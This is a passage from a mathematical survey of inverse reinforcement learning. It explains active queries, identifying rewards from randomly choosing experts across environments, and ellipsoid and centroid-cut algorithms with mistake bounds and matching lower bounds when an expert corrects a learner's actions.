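where |H| is the number of candidates and ρ depends on the noise and on how well the states split the candidates. The error falls exponentially, but ρ is at most 1/4, so the bound asks for at least 38 questions to pick one of 500 candidates with 99 per cent confidence. Perfect halving would take nine.

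Melo and Lopes acknowledge that the condition on neighbours fails if the list contains a reward for every possible policy. The learner then has to ask about every state, because an answer about one gives no information about the others. The bound also requires the learner to assume a higher error rate than the expert's true one. In their experiments the two rates were equal, which makes ρ zero, so the good results are evidence for the method but not for the bound. With 500 candidate rewards and random environments of ten states, the method matched the expert's actions slightly more often than two earlier methods, though this made little difference to how well the learned policies performed.

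A learner that asks wherever the right action is most in doubt can also waste questions. According to *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several actions may be equally good under the true reward, and then the doubt persists however often the expert answers. The learner can avoid this by choosing questions according to how much it expects the answers to reduce its uncertainty about a quantity that matters. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the loss of the learner's possible policies as that quantity. It shows that until the learner can be confident of a small loss, some question always yields at least a fixed minimum of expected information. The expected number of questions is therefore at most the initial uncertainty divided by that minimum.

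None of this removes the ambiguity left by a single environment. Melo and Lopes assume that any two candidate rewards have different optimal actions in at least one state of the environment. This excludes pairs of rewards that have the same optimal actions throughout that environment but different ones in another. No question about a state in the original environment could distinguish such rewards.

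### Experts who choose at random

So far the expert has been optimal, apart from occasional errors. An expert that picks better actions only more often reveals something else. Cao and colleagues model an expert that maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them over the actions. Such an expert takes action a in state s with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

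where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and then continuing optimally, and V(s) is the value of the state. The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between the two values, divided by λ.

Suppose an expert makes a single choice between a café worth 0.6 and an office worth 0. A strictly optimal expert always takes the café, and would do the same if the café were worth 0.01. An entropy-regularised expert with λ = 0.5 takes the café with probability 0.77, and a learner that knows λ can calculate the 0.6 from this probability. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that such random choice can be arbitrarily more informative than perfect rationality, provided that the learner models it correctly.

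However, the learner has to estimate the percentage from individual choices. After 100 choices, its estimate of the café's value has a standard error of about 0.12, and reducing this to 0.01 takes about 14,000 choices. Setting the task reward so that both places are equally attractive only lowers the number to 10,000. With a strictly optimal expert, the learner can reach the same accuracy in seven choices if it can adjust the task reward before each one. So an expert who chooses randomly is more informative when the learner sees the choice probabilities or can't adjust the task, but a strictly optimal expert is far more informative when the learner sees only single choices and controls the task reward.

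Identification results for random experts usually assume that the learner knows the probabilities. One environment then still leaves one free number per state. Cao and colleagues show that these numbers are the values of the states, and that a second environment with the same reward can pin them down. Number the environments 1 and 2, and write the reward in terms of each expert's probabilities and values. Setting the two expressions equal gives, for every state s and action a,

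$$V_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)V_1(s') - V_2(s) + \gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)V_2(s') = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

The learner knows everything here except the values V₁ and V₂. With n states and k actions there are nk linear equations for 2n unknowns, so two actions can be enough. If the environments differ suitably, the equations determine the values, and hence the reward, each up to a constant. This method also recovers the reward's scale, which the gambles of Amin and Singh do not, because the known λ sets the unit.

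The environments don't have to be very different. In an experiment by Rolland and colleagues, an agent moved on a grid of 100 squares and, with some probability, ended up on a random neighbouring square instead of the one it chose. Setting this probability to 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other was enough to satisfy their rank condition. Observing two experts with different discount factors in the same environment also satisfied it. But if the condition is only barely satisfied, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can cause large errors in the reward, so Cao and colleagues recommend checking that the system of equations is well conditioned. When the transition probabilities are estimated, the rank test may also give the wrong answer, so Rolland and colleagues give a margin that the smallest relevant singular value must exceed.

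Their condition extends to three or more environments, each of which adds n unknown values and nk equations. Rolland and colleagues also consider a learner that only wants to predict the expert in one new environment. This learner doesn't need to identify the reward fully, as long as observing an expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of possible rewards any further. In that case, every reward that fits the earlier environments gives the right policy in the new one.

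This weaker condition can hold when identification is impossible. In a grid where wind outside the agent's control pushes it from one of four directions, observing experts under four different wind distributions was enough to predict the optimal policy under any other. Rolland and colleagues found the same in a model of investment by a firm whose productivity varies independently of its actions. The rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification, but observations under two settings of this variability were enough to predict investment under a third, much more volatile one. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the same observations determined all three weights exactly.

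### Designing environments from 2022 to 2026

A learner can use these conditions to check whether a given set of environments is sufficient, but not to decide which to try next when demonstrations are hard to obtain. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) find the policy for each environment with the smallest expected loss, averaged over the rewards that the learner still thinks possible, and choose the environment where this smallest loss is largest. One of their mazes has three goals, and the expert always walks to the nearest, so repeating the maze would show the same goal every time. After three mazes chosen by their rule, the learner had located all the goals and most of the lava squares that the expert avoids. If the smallest expected loss falls to zero in every available environment, the average of the remaining rewards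 gives an optimal policy in each of them, but they prove no bound on how many demonstrations this takes.

The same idea works when people compare behaviours instead of demonstrating them. In *CRED* (2026), a robot chooses an environment and two trajectories through it, and asks a person which they prefer. The same path may cross different terrain in another environment, so changing the environment changes which features the person must weigh against each other.

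*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for an entropy-regularised expert whose λ the learner knows. The learner picks from a finite list of environments, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each environment, the learner computes a matrix that measures how strongly the expert's policy there responds to small changes in the weights. The sum of these matrices over past demonstrations shows which directions in weight space the learner has already covered, much as LinUCB's matrix A does for past actions. The learner then chooses the environment that would add most in the least-covered directions.

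The matrices depend on the reward that the learner is trying to find, so the method begins with a warm-up that goes through the list in turn until the estimate is good enough to guide the choice. After N trajectories, the largest loss in any listed environment is then at most of order

$$\frac{d_{*}\,d_U}{N},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of directions in which the list reveals anything about the weights, and d_* is a related quantity that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. The length of the list affects only the warm-up. Going round the list for the whole experiment gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. Halving the bound takes twice as many trajectories, whereas Amin and colleagues' binary search halves its error with one more task, which again reflects the difference between a random expert and an exact one.

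In experiments, the benefit of choosing tasks actively depended on the list of environments. Villin and colleagues used ten environments with 20 states and five actions, and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new ones after 100 demonstrations. When all ten differed from one another to about the same degree, active choice did little better than taking turns, with a largest loss of 0.029 for either form of active choice and 0.032 for turns. When some were near-duplicates and others isolated, the loss was 0.196 with turns, 0.165 with Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule, 0.136 with the full method and 0.126 without the warm-up. The theorem does not predict this advantage, because its bound is better than the one for taking turns only when the list is longer than d_U, and ten environments are too few. It also does not cover the best-performing version, because the proof needs the warm-up.

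With 100 random mazes, the version without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to do as well as taking turns with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule tends to avoid these, because an agent that can't reach a goal has little reward to lose. But an entropy-regularised expert in an open maze without reachable goals wanders evenly in all directions, which shows that all the squares it can reach are worth the same. A strictly optimal expert's behaviour there would reveal nothing, because any action would be optimal.

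## The ellipsoid method when tasks come from outside

A learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't place thresholds where it wants them. It has to act on each menu and task reward it is given and wait for the expert to object. Each demonstration still confines the hidden reward to one side of a flat boundary, but a badly placed boundary may remove almost nothing from the uncertainty set, so the learner may learn little from its mistake. Amin and colleagues avoid this by having the learner act as if the centre of the set were the true reward. If this leads to a mistake, the centre is wrong, and the learner can discard the part of the set on the wrong side of a boundary through the centre.

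The exact uncertainty set is awkward to work with because it can gain a new face with every mistake, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains it. The learner can describe an ellipsoid in d dimensions with just a centre and a symmetric matrix, which take 65 numbers when d = 10, however many mistakes it has made.

The ellipsoid method comes from optimisation. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver (1993), in *The Ellipsoid Method*, trace it to 1970s Soviet work by Shor and by Yudin and Nemirovskii on minimising convex functions that need not be smooth. In 1979 Khachiyan used it to prove that linear programs, which optimise a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

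Solving a linear program comes down to finding a point that satisfies a list of inequalities. The ellipsoid method tests the centre of an ellipsoid that contains all the solutions. If the centre violates an inequality, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a new, smaller ellipsoid. Once the ellipsoid is smaller than any set of solutions could be, the method concludes that there are none. Amin and colleagues use this argument in reverse. The hidden reward exists, and a small region around it remains after every cut, so the number of cuts is limited, and so is the number of mistakes.

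### The algorithm

Write c for the centre of the current ellipsoid and R for the reward of the current task. The learner proceeds as follows.

1. It starts with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every reward it considers possible. For the cube, in which each coordinate lies between −1 and 1, this is the ball of radius √d around zero.
2. In each task, it plays the action a with the highest value under the reward c + R.
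3. If the expert accepts the action, the ellipsoid stays as it is.
4. If the expert reports a mistake and demonstrates a*, the learner computes the difference v between the feature vectors of a* and a. It keeps the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c)ᵀv ≥ 0 and replaces the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains this half.

The method keeps the half containing the rewards that favour the expert's action over the learner's by at least as much as the centre does. In step 2 of the paper's pseudocode, the learner maximises cᵀx, which omits the task reward R. This must be a slip, because the proof relies on c + R and the paper's version for trajectories uses it. Without R, a cut could remove the hidden reward.

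The learner doesn't have to search for the new ellipsoid, because there is a formula for it. Describe the current one by a positive definite matrix A, so that it consists of all θ with

$$(\theta-c)^{\top}A^{-1}(\theta-c)\le 1.$$

For d of at least 2, Grötschel and his co-authors give the update, written here for the half that the learner keeps, as

$$b=\frac{Av}{\sqrt{v^{\top}Av}},\qquad c'=c+\frac{b}{d+1},\qquad A'=\frac{d^2}{d^2-1}\Big(A-\frac{2}{d+1}\,bb^{\top}\Big).$$

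The vector b runs from the centre to the point of the ellipsoid with the largest inner product with v, which is the point furthest in that direction. The centre moves a fraction 1/(d + 1) of the way there. Computing b and updating the matrix each take on the order of d² arithmetic operations, and moving the centre then takes on the order of d. With a hundred unknowns, this comes to tens of thousands of operations, which is negligible next to the planning in step 2. When there is only one unknown, the ellipsoid is an interval and the learner halves it.

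### Two cuts in two dimensions

Suppose the hidden reward is (0.2, 0.8). The learner starts with c = (0, 0) and A = 2I, where I is the identity matrix. Its ellipsoid is then a disc of radius √2 whose boundary passes through the corners of the square of possible rewards.

The first task offers the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and has no task reward. Both are worth nothing under the centre. The learner breaks the tie wrongly and plays (1, 0), which loses 0.6. The expert demonstrates (0, 1), so v = (−1, 1). Then Av = (−2, 2) and vᵀAv = 4, which gives b = (−1, 1). The new centre and matrix are

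$$c'=\Big(-\tfrac13,\ \tfrac13\Big),\qquad A'=\begin{pmatrix}16/9 & 8/9\\ 8/9 & 16/9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The area of an ellipse is proportional to the square root of the determinant of its matrix. The determinant falls from 4 to about 2.37, so the area falls to about 0.77 of its former value. The volume lemma that Amin and colleagues use guarantees only that the area falls to at most 0.85 of its former value.

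The disc, whose radius was 1.41, has become an ellipse with a half-length of 0.94 perpendicular to the cutting line and 1.63 parallel to it. The ellipse therefore contains some rewards that were outside both the disc and the original square. The method allows these impossible rewards because an ellipse is easy to store and update.

In the second task, the actions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0), and the task reward is (−0.2, −0.2). The first action is worth −0.2 under c′ + R and the second is worth 0, so the learner plays the second. The true value of the first is 0.3. The expert demonstrates it, v is (0.5, 0.5), and the formulas now give

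$$c''\approx(0.05,\ 0.72),\qquad A''=\tfrac{32}{27}\,I.$$

The ellipse is a disc again, with radius 1.09 and 0.59 of its initial area. Its centre is now close to (0.2, 0.8), partly by luck. The disc still has an area of 3.7, only slightly less than the learner's initial square, which has an area of 4.

The learner could have cut deeper in the second task. Under the centre, the demonstrated action scored 0.2 lower than the learner's, but the expert's choice shows that it scores higher under the true reward. The boundary could therefore have gone past the centre, to where the two actions are equally good. Grötschel and his co-authors also give formulas for such deep cuts. This one would have reduced the area to 0.63 of its previous value instead of 0.77. It would have removed nothing the proof below needs to keep, but deep cuts do not improve the worst case. An adversary can always choose the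 task reward R = −c, which makes every action equally good under c + R and leaves no room for a deeper cut.

### Why the volume falls

The proof of the mistake bound relies on a volume lemma that Amin and colleagues quote from the linear programming literature. If a cut through the centre of an ellipsoid removes half of it, the smallest ellipsoid containing the remaining half has at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))) times the original volume.

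It is enough to prove this for the unit ball, because a linear map turns the ball into any other ellipsoid and multiplies all volumes by the same factor. *Convex Optimization* (2014) derives the new ellipsoid by asking what it has to touch. Keep the half of the ball where the first coordinate is at least zero, and put the new centre at distance t along the first axis. The new ellipsoid should touch the ball at the tip of this half, so its half-length along the axis is 1 − t. It should also pass through the rim of the cut, so its half-length in every other direction is (1 − t)/√(1 − 2t). To check that it contains the whole half-ball, take a point of the half-ball at height s above the cut. The expression that must not exceed 1 is then at most

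$$\frac{(s-t)^2+(1-s^2)(1-2t)}{(1-t)^2}=1-\frac{2ts(1-s)}{(1-t)^2}\le 1.$$

Multiplying the half-lengths gives the volume relative to the ball. It is smallest at t = 1/(d + 1), which is the step in the update formula, and there it equals

$$\frac{d}{d+1}\Big(\frac{d^2}{d^2-1}\Big)^{(d-1)/2}.$$

Since 1 + x ≤ eˣ for every real x, the first factor is at most exp(−1/(d + 1)) and the second is at most exp(1/(2(d + 1))). Their product is at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))), which proves the lemma. A longer calculation by Grötschel and his co-authors improves the bound to exp(−1/(2d)).

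With ten unknowns, each cut discards half of the ellipsoid, but the new ellipsoid drawn around the remaining half has just under 5 per cent less volume than the old one. It shrinks to 10/11 of its length in the direction of the cut and grows by half a per cent in every other direction. Halving all its lengths means dividing the volume by 2¹⁰, which takes 139 cuts. With d unknowns, the number of cuts needed is of order d², because each cut reduces the volume by a fraction of order 1/d and halving the lengths divides the volume by 2ᵈ.

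### Bounding the mistakes

Amin and colleagues prove that the algorithm makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, whatever the tasks and however many there are. The proof has three steps before the final count.

First, a cut never removes the hidden reward. After a mistake, the expert's action is better than the learner's by more than ε under θ* + R. Under c + R it is no better, since the learner chose its own action by that reward. In symbols,

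$$(\theta_*+R)^{\top}v>\varepsilon,\qquad (c+R)^{\top}v\le 0.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels the task reward and leaves (θ* − c)ᵀv > ε. The hidden reward θ* therefore lies in the half that the learner keeps, at a positive distance from the cut.

Second, the cut passes through the centre, so by the lemma each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most exp(−1/(2(d + 1))).

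Third, a small cube around the hidden reward also survives. Any reward θ that a cut removes satisfies (θ − c)ᵀv < 0. (The paper prints θ + c here, which is a misprint, since the centre would then not cancel in the next line.) Subtracting this from the previous inequality gives

$$\varepsilon<(\theta_*-\theta)^{\top}v\le 2\,\max_j|\theta_*(j)-\theta(j)|.$$

The last step holds because the absolute values in each feature vector add up to at most 1, so those in v add up to at most 2. Therefore, no cut removes a reward that is within ε/2 of the hidden one in every coordinate.

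If the hidden reward sits in a corner of the original cube, part of this neighbourhood lies outside the cube, and the first ellipsoid may not have contained it. But a cube with sides of length ε/2 always lies inside, and a ball of radius ε/4 fits in that. The ellipsoid can therefore never have less volume than this ball. It started as a ball of radius √d, so after M mistakes

$$\frac{M}{2(d+1)}\le d\ln\sqrt d-d\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{4}=d\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

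and multiplying by 2(d + 1) gives the bound. For some typical values it comes to the following (rounded):

| Unknowns d | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 76 | 104 |
| 10 | 1,065 | 1,571 | 2,078 |
| 100 | 121,028 | 167,540 | 214,052 |

The mistake bound grows much faster with the number of unknowns, d, than with a stricter tolerance. With a hundred unknowns and full control over the tasks, the learner could find every coordinate to within 0.01 from seven demonstrations. When the tasks come from outside, it is guaranteed only to make at most 167,540 mistakes. Part of this gap is unavoidable, but the lower bound in the same paper grows only in proportion to d, so the algorithm may be far from the best possible.

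Some of the estimates behind the bound are also loose. For ten unknowns and ε = 0.01, using the exact volume ratio, and the volume of the small cube instead of that of the ball inside it, lowers the bound from 1,571 to 1,306. The original bound falls by more, 507, if the learner knows from the start that every coordinate lies between −0.1 and 0.1, because the first ball is then a tenth as wide.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. The learner may go through a thousand similar tasks without a mistake and then make one on the first task of a new kind.

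*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) applies the same argument to a problem where each task has a known context and an unknown matrix maps the context to the reward weights. The learner treats the matrix as one long vector and keeps an ellipsoid around it. Again, each mistake gives a cut with a margin of ε, and a small ball around the true vector stays inside the ellipsoid, so the number of updates is at most polynomial.

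### What the expert has to do

The bound limits the number of demonstrations, but the expert still has to give a yes-or-no verdict in every task. With ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.01, an expert that supervises a million tasks gives at most 1,571 demonstrations but a million verdicts.

These verdicts don't have to be exact, because the proof uses ε only as a lower bound on the loss from each reported mistake. If the expert overlooks a loss above ε, the learner misses a correction, but the bound still holds for the mistakes the expert reports. If the expert also objects to losses as small as 0.001, the bound holds with 0.001 in place of ε. A wrong demonstration is more serious because the resulting cut may remove the hidden reward, and the algorithm has no step for restoring it.

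The learner uses only part of what it sees. A demonstration also shows that the expert's action is at least as good as every other action on the menu, but these comparisons have no guaranteed margin. A cut based on one of them could pass arbitrarily close to the hidden reward and remove part of the small cube that the proof depends on. A task without a mistake shows that no action beats the learner's by more than ε, but the centre already satisfies this condition, so the condition cannot justify a cut through the centre.

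The bound does not depend on the number of actions because each cut compares just two of them. The ellipsoid method is useful for optimisation problems with too many constraints to list for the same reason. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through n cities. A standard linear program that approximates this problem has about 2ⁿ inequalities. The ellipsoid method can still solve the linear program in polynomial time because a fast procedure finds a violated inequality whenever there is one. In the repeated problem, the expert supplies the violated inequality.

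### Rounding and thin ellipsoids

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the formula for b contains a square root, so a computer has to round. Rounding the centre shifts the ellipsoid, and rounding the matrix changes its shape. Either could leave the hidden reward outside the ellipsoid, and then there would be no guarantee that later ellipsoids contain it.

Grötschel and colleagues allow for rounding error by making each new ellipsoid slightly larger than the exact update requires. They replace the factor d²/(d² − 1) in the matrix update with (2d² + 3)/(2d²). For ten unknowns this raises the factor from 1.010 to 1.015, which covers the rounding error if the learner keeps enough digits. Each cut then multiplies the volume by at most exp(−1/(5d)). This slower rate raises the bound from 1,571 to about 3,571.

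The number of digits required is a bigger obstacle. Their proof requires eight binary digits after the point for every cut the method might make, which here means more than 28,000 digits in every number. They admit that such requirements are hardly ever met in practice. An implementation would use ordinary fixed precision and lose the formal guarantee.

Thin ellipsoids make rounding errors worse. Many cuts in the same direction make the ellipsoid thin in that direction, and Grötschel and colleagues warn of ellipsoids kilometres long and millimetres wide. In the repeated problem, this could happen if task after task tests the same trade-off with a slightly different task reward. After 50 cuts in one direction, a ball in ten dimensions becomes about 150 times as wide in the other directions as in that one. The tolerance limits this somewhat, because a mistake is possible only if √(vᵀAv) is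 greater than ε, so the learner never cuts in a direction where the ellipsoid is already very thin.

The centre can also drift out of the original cube, since the ellipsoid extends beyond it. The learner would then act on a reward it knows is impossible. Amin and colleagues fix this with an extra cut. If a coordinate of the centre is above 1, for example, the learner removes the half of the ellipsoid in which that coordinate is even larger, and it repeats this until the centre is back in the cube. These cuts need no demonstration and remove no possible reward. They also shrink the volume by the usual factor, so the bound of 1,571 applies to the total number of mistakes and extra cuts. Amin and colleagues need this step for their version with trajectories, where the error in a demonstration matters more when the centre is far from the hidden reward.

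### A slow method

Optimisers rarely use the ellipsoid method. *Convex Optimization* attributes this to the volume shrinking little faster than the guaranteed rate, even on easy problems. In Algorithm 1, every mistake shrinks the volume by the same factor, which depends only on d. Todd (2023), in *The ellipsoid method redux*, improved the choice of cuts for systems of linear inequalities and still found that the number of steps grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the dimension. This suggests that the near-quadratic growth is not just an artefact of the worst-case analysis, though Todd's test problems were not sequences of expert tasks.

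Slow convergence is also a bigger problem here than in linear programming, because each extra step is another mistake and requires another demonstration from the expert, rather than just a little more computing time. More computation per cut is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the number of cuts.

One method keeps the exact uncertainty set, with all its faces, and acts on the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. Zhou (2026), in *Sharp Volume Contraction of a Centrally Cut John Ellipsoid*, determines the exact worst-case factor by which a cut through this centre reduces the volume of the largest inscribed ellipsoid. The factor is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.80 in ten, and it never exceeds √e/2, or about 0.82, in any dimension.

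The proof of Amin and colleagues works for this choice of centre too. The largest ellipsoid inside the original cube is the unit ball, and a ball of radius ε/4 always fits in what remains, so the number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{d\,\ln(4/\varepsilon)}{\ln 2-\tfrac12}.$$

For ten unknowns and ε = 0.01 this is 310 instead of 1,571, and it grows only in proportion to d. But the learner has to solve a convex optimisation problem after every mistake, which gets larger as the cuts accumulate. Cuts through the centroid reduce the number of mistakes further, but the exact centroid is even harder to compute.

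## How many mistakes no learner can avoid

The ellipsoid algorithm's mistake bound grows roughly with the square of d, the number of unknowns. A better algorithm might lower this bound, but Amin and colleagues prove that a sequence of tasks can force any learner, even one that randomises its choices, to make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

### Forcing the learner to guess

The proof draws each coordinate of the hidden reward θ* independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. If a learner makes M mistakes on average over these draws, then for some particular θ* it makes at least M mistakes in expectation, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

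Every task offers two actions. The first has a feature vector of zeros and is worth 0. The second has a single 1 in some coordinate j and is worth θ*(j) + R(j), so the learner has to decide whether θ*(j) lies above or below −R(j). Each phase consists of d tasks, one for each coordinate. In the first phase, the task reward R is zero and θ*(j) is as likely to be positive as negative, so any learner picks the worse action with probability 1/2.

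Suppose for now that each task reveals the exact sign of θ*(j) + R(j). After the first phase, the learner knows whether θ*(j) lies between −1 and 0 or between 0 and 1. The adversary that sets the tasks then sets R(j) to minus the midpoint of that interval, which is 1/2 or −1/2. The value of the second action is again equally likely to be positive or negative, so the learner has to guess again. Each phase halves the interval, and the next R(j) centres the possible values of θ*(j) + R(j) on zero again.

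A wrong choice counts as a mistake only if it loses more than ε. In phase m, the value of the second action is uniform between −h and h, where h = 2^(1−m), so either choice is a mistake with probability

$$\frac{h-\epsilon}{2h}=\frac12-\frac{\epsilon}{2h}.$$

The chance of a mistake on each task is at least 1/4 when h ≥ 2ε, which holds for ⌊log₂(1/ε)⌋ phases (rounded down). Each phase has d tasks, so the learner makes at least (d/4)⌊log₂(1/ε)⌋ mistakes on average. With ten unknowns (d = 10) and ε = 0.01, there are six phases and the learner makes at least 15 mistakes on average.

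### Correcting for the tolerance

In the actual protocol, the learner finds out only whether its loss exceeded ε. If it plays the first action and the expert objects, the second action must be worth more than ε. If the expert accepts, the second action is worth at most ε, so its value could still be slightly positive. The remaining interval is therefore ε shorter than half after a mistake and ε longer than half after an accepted choice.

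The adversary recentres whichever interval remains. This uses only what the learner already knows, so the task reward gives nothing away. The interval is shortest if the learner has made a mistake in every earlier phase, and its length in phase m is then

$$\ell_m = 2^{2-m}(1+\epsilon)-2\epsilon.$$

The probability of a mistake is at least 1/2 − ε/ℓ_m, because a longer interval only makes mistakes more likely. For ε = 0.01 the figures are:

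| Phase | Shortest possible interval | Probability of a mistake, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.485 | 0.479 |
| 4 | 0.233 | 0.457 |
| 5 | 0.106 | 0.406 |
| 6 | 0.043 | 0.268 |

Amin and colleagues use a slightly lower estimate of the probability and count only the phases in which this estimate is at least a quarter. The expected number of mistakes is then at least

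$$\frac d4\Big\lfloor \log_2\frac{2}{5\epsilon}\Big\rfloor .$$

In the example this is five phases and 12.5 mistakes. Adding up the probabilities in the table gives a better bound from the same tasks, 2.6 mistakes per coordinate, or 26 in all.

For a learner that doesn't randomise, the bound rises to 60. The adversary can predict each of its choices, so there is a hidden reward for which all of them are wrong. The interval shrinks as in the table, and each coordinate allows six mistakes before its interval becomes too short for another. The ellipsoid algorithm is such a learner if it breaks ties by a fixed rule.

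These bounds carry over to decision processes through the conversion described earlier, so some sequence of decision processes with |S| states forces an expected number of mistakes of order |S| log(1/ε). With 11 states, the figures of 12.5, 26 and 60 still hold for any discount factor.

Random tasks can cause almost as many mistakes as adversarial ones, but it takes many more of them. Suppose that R(j) is drawn at random between −1 and 1 in each task, and ignore the tolerance. The nth question about a coordinate is in doubt only if no earlier threshold separates the new threshold from θ*(j). This has probability 2/(n + 1), and the best guess is then wrong a quarter of the time. Over 100 questions about each of ten coordinates, the best learner makes about 21 mistakes. The adversary forces 26 in 60 tasks, compared with 1,000 tasks here.

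### Counting yes-or-no answers

When the learner chose the tasks, seven demonstrations were enough to find every coordinate to within 0.01, however many coordinates there were. This is compatible with a lower bound that grows with d because the tasks in the two settings yield different numbers of answers.

To find d = 10 coordinates to within 0.01, the learner needs at least 10 log₂(100), or about 66, yes-or-no answers. When the learner designed the environment, each demonstration provided d answers, so seven provided 70. In the lower bound, each task provides only one answer, about a single coordinate. The learner therefore needs about d times as many tasks, and it guesses wrong in up to half of them.

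The thresholds are nearly the same in both settings. Binary search puts each threshold in the middle of the remaining interval because the answer is most informative there, and the adversary does so because the learner is least able to predict the answer there. Such questions help a learner that may ask before it acts, but they cause mistakes for one that must act first.

*Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016) proves a similar lower bound for a related problem. In each round the learner sees a unit vector u, guesses its inner product θᵀu with a hidden vector θ, and finds out whether the guess was too high or too low. A doctor who adjusts a drug's dose to each patient's characteristics might learn this way. A guess counts as a mistake if it is off by more than ε.

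Asking about the coordinates in turn forces the learner to make at least order d log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes. The √d appears because the hidden vector has length at most 1, so the proof uses a cube with sides of 1/√d. Here the learner picks the thresholds itself, and knowing all the questions in advance wouldn't help it.

### Cutting through the centroid

The lower bound is proportional to d, but the ellipsoid algorithm's upper bound is roughly proportional to d². The ellipsoid method gives up most of what each cut removes when it draws a new ellipsoid around the remaining half. To avoid this, the learner can keep the exact uncertainty set K and act on its centroid,

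$$z=\frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}(K)}\int_K \theta\,d\theta .$$

According to *Convex Optimization*, Levin and Newman independently proposed this choice of centre in 1965 for minimising convex functions.

Grünbaum proved in 1960 that a cut through the set's centroid leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37 per cent, on each side. As Lobel and his co-authors explain, the proof starts by slicing the set parallel to the cut. By Brunn's theorem, the (d − 1)th root of a slice's volume, which acts as a kind of radius, is a concave function of the slice's position. Among sets with this property, a cut through the centroid divides cones most unevenly.

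The centroid of a cone lies 1/(d + 1) of the way from its base to its tip. If the cut is parallel to the base, the part towards the tip is a copy of the whole cone, shrunk by a factor of d/(d + 1), and its share of the volume is

$$\Big(\frac{d}{d+1}\Big)^d .$$

This is 4/9 for a triangle and falls towards 1/e as d grows. (*Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) prints this expression as the largest share that either part can have. This must be a slip, since in two or more dimensions the parts would then add up to less than the whole.)

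Combining Grünbaum's theorem with the 2017 proof gives a better mistake bound. The learner starts with the cube of possible rewards, whose volume is 2ᵈ. In each task it plays the best action under z + R, and after a mistake it discards the part of K where (θ − z)ᵀv is negative. Here v is again the expert's feature vector minus the learner's. The earlier argument for what survives a cut never used the shape of the set, only that the cut passes through the point on which the learner acted. A cube with sides of length ε/2 therefore always remains. Each mistake leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/e of the volume, so after M mistakes

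$$\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)^M 2^d\ \ge\ \Big(\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big)^d,
\qquad\text{and so}\qquad
M\ \le\ \frac{d\,\ln(4/\epsilon)}{0.459}.$$

For ten unknowns and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 131, compared with 1,571 for the ellipsoid algorithm. For a hundred unknowns, it is 1,306 instead of 167,540. Using the exact share for ten dimensions lowers the 131 to 123.

The new upper bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so the ellipsoid method's extra factor of d isn't inherent to the problem. For deterministic learners, the lower and upper bounds in the example are 60 and 123, and their ratio approaches a value of at most about 1.5 as the tolerance shrinks. Neither bound depends on the number of actions on the menu, so large menus can't force many more mistakes than menus of two.

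The two tasks that illustrated the ellipsoid method also show how the two methods differ. The square of possible rewards has area 4 and centroid (0, 0). After the first mistake, the learner keeps the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), whose centroid (−1/3, 1/3) happens to be the centre of the ellipse too. After the second, it keeps the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), whose centroid is (0, 2/3). Both methods make the same mistakes and reach similar estimates, but the final triangle has area 1 and the final ellipse has area 3.7.

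### Why the expert's verdict matters

The closest published result is a remark by Lobel and colleagues that their learner, if told about its mistakes, could halve the volume of the uncertainty set each time and would make only order d log(1/ε) mistakes. Their learner can cut the set exactly in half because it sees the direction of the cut before it guesses. In the repeated problem, the direction depends on which action the expert demonstrates, so the learner needs a centre that works for every direction. Gollapudi and colleagues use Grünbaum's theorem for the same reason when the expert shows its choice in every task.

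Later papers have used both methods. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* uses the ellipsoid method, and its bound grows with the square of the number of entries in the unknown matrix. Centroid cuts would make this growth linear, up to a logarithmic factor, because the paper's proof also preserves a small region around the true matrix. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) uses centroid cuts to bound the number of mistakes for menus with a discrete structure called M-convexity. The bound is of order d log d and does not depend on a tolerance.

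In the problem that Lobel and colleagues actually study, the learner is not told whether its guess was off by more than ε. They show that a learner that cuts through the centroid after every guess can then make order d² log(1/(ε√d)) mistakes, which is no better than the ellipsoid method. This is because a cut after a nearly correct guess can pass arbitrarily close to the hidden vector, so no small cube is sure to remain intact.

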